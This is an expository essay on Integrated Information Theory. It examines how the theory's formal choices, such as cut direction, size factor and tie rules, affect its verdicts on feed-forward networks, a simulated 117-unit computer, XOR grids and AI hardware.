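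Weak IIT doesn't need a unique formula. One measure might distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia, and another might track changes in what a person perceives. If two measures gave different results for the same brain, researchers could test which one better predicts what people report, without having to decide which one is identical to consciousness. The equal prior and the size factor would become practical choices, and researchers could keep whichever versions worked best.

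The evidence from the perturbational complexity index fits this more modest theory as well as it fits strong IIT. Researchers designed the index to capture how varied and widespread the brain's response is, and its success supports the idea that both properties matter for consciousness. The index doesn't test the minimum partition, the exclusion rule or the sum that gives Φ. According to the review, the results are arguably also compatible with other theories, including global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain.

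As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could also hold that the physical properties in IIT's postulates are necessary and sufficient for consciousness without claiming that consciousness is identical to them. This intermediate position would reduce the need for an exact formula for Φ, since the amount would no longer be part of the claim. But it would still require a definite φ_s, because a system meets the exclusion postulate only if its φ_s is higher than that of every overlapping system.

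Weak IIT also avoids that requirement, but it no longer applies automatically to every physical system. A measure that tracks consciousness in human brains may do so because of features those brains share, and it could fail in a system built differently.

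## How far do verdicts on machines depend on these choices?

Strong IIT applies to machines as well as brains, and its developers have used it to judge several kinds of machine. A verdict is firmer if some cut makes no difference to the system, because the loss across that cut is then zero under almost any measure and stays zero after division by a size factor. If every cut makes some difference, the verdict depends on how large the losses are, and most of the formal choices can affect it.

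### Parts that don't interact

Nearly every formula assigns zero integrated information to two computers with no connection between them, so they don't count as one system. In a table of 15 measures, Tegmark marks 13 as zero whenever a system consists of two parts that don't affect each other. The exceptions are φ^B, the whole-minus-sum measure that Barrett and Seth proposed, and φ^ots, the mutual information between the two parts' histories. Both depend on initial correlations between the parts. For the two matching bits that made φ^B negative, φ^ots is 1 bit.

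The zero also depends on which groupings count as units. In Tegmark's two unconnected pairs, unit 1 swaps states with unit 3, and unit 2 with unit 4. A modeller could group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and count each group as on when both its members are on. The two groups then copy each other perfectly. By hand calculation, their φ_s is 2 ibits if cuts are allowed only between groups.

*Intrinsic units* rules out this grouping because units 1 and 2 have no connection and so can't form a larger unit. The same rule keeps integrated information at zero for feed-forward networks. Without it, a modeller could make these networks look like loops by grouping units from different layers.

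On the practical variants that count shared noise as integration, two unconnected chips that process the same stream of data could also look integrated.

### Signals that never return

Many more formulas disagree about feed-forward systems. Take a unit A that switches on or off at random and a unit B that copies A's last state. The selected effect has a probability of 1/2, because B's next state is certain and A's is random. Severing the line from A to B lowers this probability to 1/4, a loss of 0.5 ibits. But IIT 4.0 also allows a cut that severs only B's influence on A. B has no influence on A, so this cut changes nothing and φ_s is zero.

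If only two-way cuts were allowed, the same pair would have a φ_s of 0.5 ibits. Tegmark's best-fit measure over both moments, φ^M, gives 1 bit, because the histories of A and B share one bit (B's next state is A's present state) and their starting states share none.

The direction of the cuts is enough to produce this zero. Cutting from B to A changes neither the cause side nor the effect side, so taking the greater value instead of the lesser would still give zero. In Tegmark's scheme, where cuts have no direction, taking the lesser value produces the zero. His table lists which measures are zero when influence runs only into a part, as from the retina into the brain, and which are zero when it runs only out of it.

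| Measures that vanish for | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Both inward-only and outward-only pathways | 4 |
| Only one of the two | 4 |
| Neither | 7 |

The four measures in the first row are the IIT 3.0 measure and three versions of Tegmark's "2.5" hybrid. All four take the lesser of a cause value and an effect value. So only a minority of the published measures give IIT's verdict on feed-forward systems.

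It depends on IIT's premise that a part of a system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. Someone who thinks one-way influence is enough to join two things would reject that premise, and a different measure of probability wouldn't settle the disagreement.

According to Albantakis and colleagues, a feed-forward system can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any discrete system with feedback. A conscious system and an unconscious one could therefore behave identically. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, examine the assumption behind this conclusion, that the unity of experience makes physical feedback necessary for consciousness.

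Adding a single connection can raise φ_s from zero. Four units in a row, each copying the one before, have a φ_s of zero. If the first unit also copies the last, φ_s is 2 ibits. If that added connection is so unreliable that the first unit matches the last only 51 per cent of the time, φ_s is about 0.015 ibits by hand calculation. Even with this tiny score, the set is a candidate for consciousness and has to be compared with rival sets.

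The feed-forward result does not apply directly to a language model. The model's layers usually form a feed-forward network while it computes one word or part of a word, but IIT applies to the physical machine, not the network that its software describes. Ordinary computer hardware contains a lot of feedback. For example, many memory circuits hold a bit by feeding their output back to their input.

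### A computer of 117 units

IIT's developers reached a verdict on conventional computers long before anyone calculated it. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) wrote that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of a human brain. The published version of *Consciousness* compares such a simulation to one of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But the computer itself is as real as a brain, so the theory has to assess its physical parts. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports that Tononi and Koch expected a brain-like electronic device to be conscious, but not a brain emulation on a conventional computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) more cautiously says that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it runs.

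Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, finally tested the claim on a model. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarize the design and results. The system to be simulated has four on–off units, called P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulates it has 117 units and resembles a conventional stored-program machine:

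- Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
- Other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's transition table.
- A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the current data with the program to find the next state.
- Buffers hold that next state until a clock lets the data registers take it up.

The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target. The two systems then go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

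The target's four units form one complex with a Φ that is high for its size, but the computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the system's states. The computer's complexes also remain simple when it simulates a target that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells from their neighbours, even though the target's structure changes substantially.

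The calculation shows that the computer lacks a single experience like the one IIT attributes to the target. It doesn't show that the computer has no consciousness, because in IIT each of the 24 complexes has a minimal experience of its own.

#### What the wiring settles

The whole computer has zero integrated information because there is a way to cut it that makes no difference. The clock alone may explain this. If the clock drives the other units and receives nothing back, as in an ordinary design, cutting the connections from those units to the clock changes nothing, because there are none.

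More generally, every unit in a complex must be able to influence every other, directly or through other members of the complex. The wiring diagram therefore limits which units can form a complex. Within IIT 4.0, replacing the intrinsic difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence or changing the size factor wouldn't change that limit. Allowing only two-way cuts would change it, because severing the clock's outgoing lines usually makes a difference.

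But the design also contains a loop, in which data pass from the registers through the multiplexer and buffers and back. A model of three units shows that the rule for units outside such a loop can affect whether the units in it form a complex. A clock, C, flips at every step. When it is on, two data units, D and E, swap states, and when it is off, each keeps its own.

Suppose the clock is on now. D and E are about to swap, so cutting the connections between them would change their effects. But the clock was off one step earlier, so neither unit's present state came from the other, and the cut makes no difference to their causes. The published IIT 4.0 takes the lesser of the cause and effect values, which is zero. When the clock is off, the cut changes their causes but not their effects, so the lesser value is again zero. Under this rule, the clock by itself is the only complex, with a φ_s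 of 1 ibit.

When the clock is on, the preprint's rule treats D and E as units that always copy each other, because it holds outside units at their present state for causes too. Their φ_s is then 2 ibits. These are hand calculations. So a change the developers made between the preprint and the published text can decide whether a clocked loop counts as a conscious system. Findlay's computer is far more complicated, but it also has a clock that controls when its registers take up new data.

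#### What depends on comparing scores

Among the overlapping sets that the wiring allows, the one with the highest φ_s is the complex. Marshall and colleagues attribute the computer's small complexes partly to bottlenecks, central components through which most influence must pass. A cut at a bottleneck gives a low φ_s, but not zero if influence also returns through it. How low depends on the measure and the size factor, so another measure could rank some larger set above the smaller ones, as it did with the noisy loops of two and four units.

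Ties are also likely in this kind of machine, because its many identical units follow exact rules. If the smallest loss among tied cuts were used instead of the largest, a pair of perfect copiers would score no more than a single unit that keeps its own state. Some small systems could then stop qualifying as complexes or tie with their competitors. A large complex wouldn't necessarily appear, but the published result doesn't rule that out for other formulas.

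#### Larger units

At a coarser grain, however, where each of the four data registers counts as a unit and each step lasts eight updates, the registers have exactly the transition table of P, Q, R and S, because the computer simulates that table. A calculation starting from this description would give the computer the same φ_s and Φ as the system it simulates.

IIT's rules for larger units forbid the description because two larger units can't share constituents or background, and the four registers depend on the same multiplexer and program. Each larger unit must also be integrated within itself. According to Marshall and colleagues, the computer's real units don't match its function, and its bottlenecks rule out a complex with a high Φ at larger grains too. This part of the verdict depends heavily on the limits in *Intrinsic units*. The developers have a reason for the ban on sharing, since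 without it one multiplexer would count four times, once as part of what each register does. But under a theory with looser limits, the target could exist inside the computer.

An exhaustive search of larger grains isn't feasible. A single on–off unit read over eight updates has 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences, and there are about 10⁷⁷ ways to sort those into "on" and "off". The claim about larger grains therefore has to rest on arguments from the computer's architecture.

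#### The 2026 revision

The formula of Mayner and colleagues changes the comparison between the target and the computer more than any of these choices. The units in both systems appear to be deterministic. If they are, the formula gives both systems a score of zero at the finest grain, so their scores no longer differ.

Marshall and colleagues already list having alternatives as a requirement for consciousness, and they plan to add randomness to both the target and a brain-like computer. Under the revised formula, it might also be impossible to build a larger unit from deterministic parts, because the present rules require its constituents to have a φ_s above zero.

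The revision gives a new reason for real computers to score low. Engineers design digital hardware to be predictable. If a billion units each failed independently once in 10¹⁵ updates, the uncertainty about their next state would cap φ_s at about 1.4 millionths of an ibit. This figure is a hand calculation based on an invented failure rate, but the cap applies however the units are connected. A set of units with a tiny φ_s could still be a complex if no overlapping set scored higher.

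#### Has anyone repeated the calculation with other choices?

No published work appears to have done so. Marshall and colleagues propose a research programme that would vary the computer's architecture and look for faster approximations, but keep the formula.

To test the formula, researchers would instead keep the 117-unit transition table fixed and change one rule at a time, such as the measure of difference, the size factor, the tie rule or the treatment of outside units. After each change, they would list the complexes again and check whether any contained all four data registers and the multiplexer.

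The first step needs only the wiring diagram, which shows which units can influence one another in both directions. The remaining steps are hard because 117 units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets. The original calculation used shortcuts that the bottlenecks made possible, and each new formula would need its own proof that those shortcuts still worked.

### Grids of logic gates

Critics also object that IIT attributes too much consciousness to simple machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known version of this objection in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He argued that a theory of consciousness should at least agree with common sense about clear cases, and that the circuits that correct errors on a DVD are clearly not conscious.

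He used a simplified measure. For each cut into parts A and B, he randomized the inputs from A, measured the resulting uncertainty in B's outputs, did the same in the other direction, and added the two results. As in IIT 2.0, he used a size factor to help choose the cut but left it out of the reported value.

Aaronson's first example has *n* units, each holding a number from 0 to *p* − 1. At every step, the system multiplies the list of numbers by a Vandermonde matrix, which is used in error-correcting codes. Every part of the output depends as much as possible on every part of the input, so all cuts tie for the lowest score, although their raw values range from 2 log₂ *p* to *n* log₂ *p*. Aaronson could not find a rule for choosing between them. The rule of Balduzzi and Tononi would select the smallest value, which does not depend on *n*, and a rule like that of IIT 4.0 would select the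 largest.

Aaronson removed the tie by using only half the rows of the matrix and repeating each one. This makes the system less integrated, but one cut into equal halves then has the lowest score, with a value of (*n*/2) log₂ *p*. He argued that with enough units, the system's value would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

That result depends on the size factor. Without it, cutting off one unit would lose only 2 log₂ *p*, so the measure could never exceed that. Aaronson worried that the example showed "a disturbing non-robustness in the definition of Φ", but he thought the broader objection would still hold under a better definition. He expected similar results from expander graphs, which are sparse networks in which large groups of nodes are always well connected to the rest. To answer the complaint that his systems had no feedback, he proposed feeding each output back in as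 the next input.

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi's written reply accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Tononi argued that the experience of looking at a blank wall contains countless locations and the relations between them, and that a grid has a matching structure of causes and effects.

Aaronson answered that seeing a wall is different from being one. He also pointed out that when Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory makes the cerebellum unconscious, he relies on a judgement that people make before they have a theory.

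On Aaronson's measure, a square grid of *n* gates scores about √*n*, while a single line of gates stays close to a small constant. He asked why a wall should have experience if a rope doesn't, since someone looking at a rope also sees locations in order. The size factor is again part of the answer. Without it, cutting off a single gate would limit both the line and the grid to about 2 bits.

#### Does the high value survive in IIT 4.0?

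Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the √*n* result holds even if every gate in the grid is off and nothing ever changes. That case is simple enough to work out under the later formulas. Each gate reads its immediate neighbours and switches on if an odd number of them were on. If noise replaces one of its inputs, the gate is equally likely to be on or off, so a cut loses 1 ibit on the effect side for every gate it disturbs.

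The cause side depends on how many earlier states would have led to "all off". A 10 by 10 grid of gates has 1,024 such states, because each of the 2¹⁰ possible patterns in the first row determines the rows below it. The formula multiplies each loss on the cause side by the probability of the selected cause, which is 1/1,024 here. In a 10 by 11 grid, only one earlier state leads to "all off", so that probability is 1 and the losses are not reduced.

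The table shows φ_s for the whole grid in both cases. (These are hand calculations. "About" marks the value for the weakest cut found without an exhaustive search.)

| Formula | 10 by 10 gates | 10 by 11 gates |
|---|---|---|
| IIT 4.0 (2023) | Below 0.1 | About 9 |
| The same, without the probability in front of the logarithm | About 8 | About 9 |
| The same, without the size factor | 0.001 | 1 |
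| Revision by Mayner and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Practical variants, from observed frequencies | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains zeros because a grid that never changes carries no information in its observed behaviour.

In IIT 4.0, then, some grids still have a high value, while others that look almost the same do not. For a grid of 30 by 30 gates, φ_s is less than a millionth of an ibit. A smaller set of gates inside the grid might then be the one selected under exclusion, but checking this would take a much longer search. Grids of other gates may behave differently, particularly if the gates are noisy. The result at least weakens the common assumption that any large XOR grid would be one highly conscious system under the current theory.

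The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* makes that assumption but disputes what follows from it. It accepts that an inactive grid's Φ grows without limit as gates are added, but argues that the grid's experience would still be minimal. The grid would experience only an empty space, without even the passage of time, and this experience would never develop because the grid stays in the same state. The review suggests several quantities in place of Φ, of which only the average would be high for the grid.

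This is a reasonable way to make the conclusion less strange, but it changes the theory. Albantakis and colleagues say that a system that never changes may still be phenomenally "alive". On their definition, a grid with an enormous Φ has an enormous amount of consciousness, however dull the experience. The review concedes that it may still seem wrong for an inactive grid to have any consciousness.

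The case has some bearing on certain AI chips, which multiply matrices with large grids of identical processing units called systolic arrays. In the usual design, data pass through the grid in fixed directions and don't return. Under the one-way rule, such a grid would not form a single complex, so Tononi's conclusion about XOR grids wouldn't apply to it.

### From small models to real chips

According to the same review, nobody has calculated IIT's quantities for a realistic model of any physical system. Researchers have used models made of a few on–off units that have no smaller parts. Findlay's computer is large by these standards, but an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, each with physical structure of its own. Applying the published verdict to such a chip, or to a language model running on it, is an extrapolation.

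Marshall and colleagues point out that researchers can derive an engineered machine's transition table from its design, without having to intervene on every part. This is an advantage over a brain, but it applies only at the level the design describes. Below the level of logic gates, voltages have no natural set of discrete states, and charge left over from earlier operations can make the next state in a description depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

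The zero values of φ_s that follow from wiring are also less certain in a physical device. A circuit diagram shows a gate receiving a signal and sending nothing back, but in a real circuit the receiving gate slightly loads the one that drives it, neighbouring wires disturb each other, and all the gates draw on the same power supply. Influence therefore runs both ways almost everywhere, though it is usually extremely weak in one direction. As with the poor return wire, φ_s would then be very small instead of zero, and the verdict would again depend on comparing small numbers. IIT's developers could answer that these effects are negligible at the grain of logic gates, but they would have to show that this is the grain with the highest φ_s.

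The claim that software makes no difference is also an extrapolation. The model computer's complexes stayed much the same with two different targets. But the contents of memory are part of a computer's physical state, and they determine which signals get through a multiplexer. In the model with the clock, whether D and E affected each other depended on the state of a third unit. A language model's parameters occupy billions of memory cells across many chips, and nobody has checked whether loading a different model would change the complexes.

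According to the review, if IIT is right, all matter belongs to some conscious system at every moment, though nearly all of these systems are tiny and have almost no content. A negative verdict on a chip would therefore mean that nothing in it is large and structured enough to resemble human experience, not that the chip lacks experience altogether.

Approximation is of limited help. Marshall and colleagues propose estimating φ_s from random samples of states and cuts, with a margin of error. A random sample would probably miss the few cuts that make no difference to the system, such as one that separates a clock from everything it drives, so the estimate would be too high.

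The choice of formula would probably matter most for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel, two-way connections of nervous systems. Marshall and colleagues expect these chips to lack the bottlenecks of a conventional computer and suggest that they could host complexes with a high Φ. Without bottlenecks, the shortcuts that made the 117-unit calculation possible no longer work. If influence also runs both ways throughout the chip, every cut causes some loss, and the verdict depends entirely on how the formula measures and compares those losses.
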